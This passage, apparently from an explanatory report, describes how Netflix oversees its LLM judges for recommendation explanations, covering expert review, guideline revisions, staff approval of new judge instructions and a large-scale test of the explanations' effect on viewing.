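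The weekly reading also revealed problems that the scores missed. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing, and some compared stand-up comedians who had little in common beyond their labels in the catalogue. When such a problem recurs, the experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for the raters and the judges together. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of the blog post, a member of staff reads any new instructions for a judge and has to approve them before they take effect. Netflix keeps the previous version in case it needs to restore it.

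The main test covered tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with something to watch. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the gains show that the explanations were useful, but not how much the judges contributed. To measure that, Netflix would have to show some members explanations that no judge had checked.
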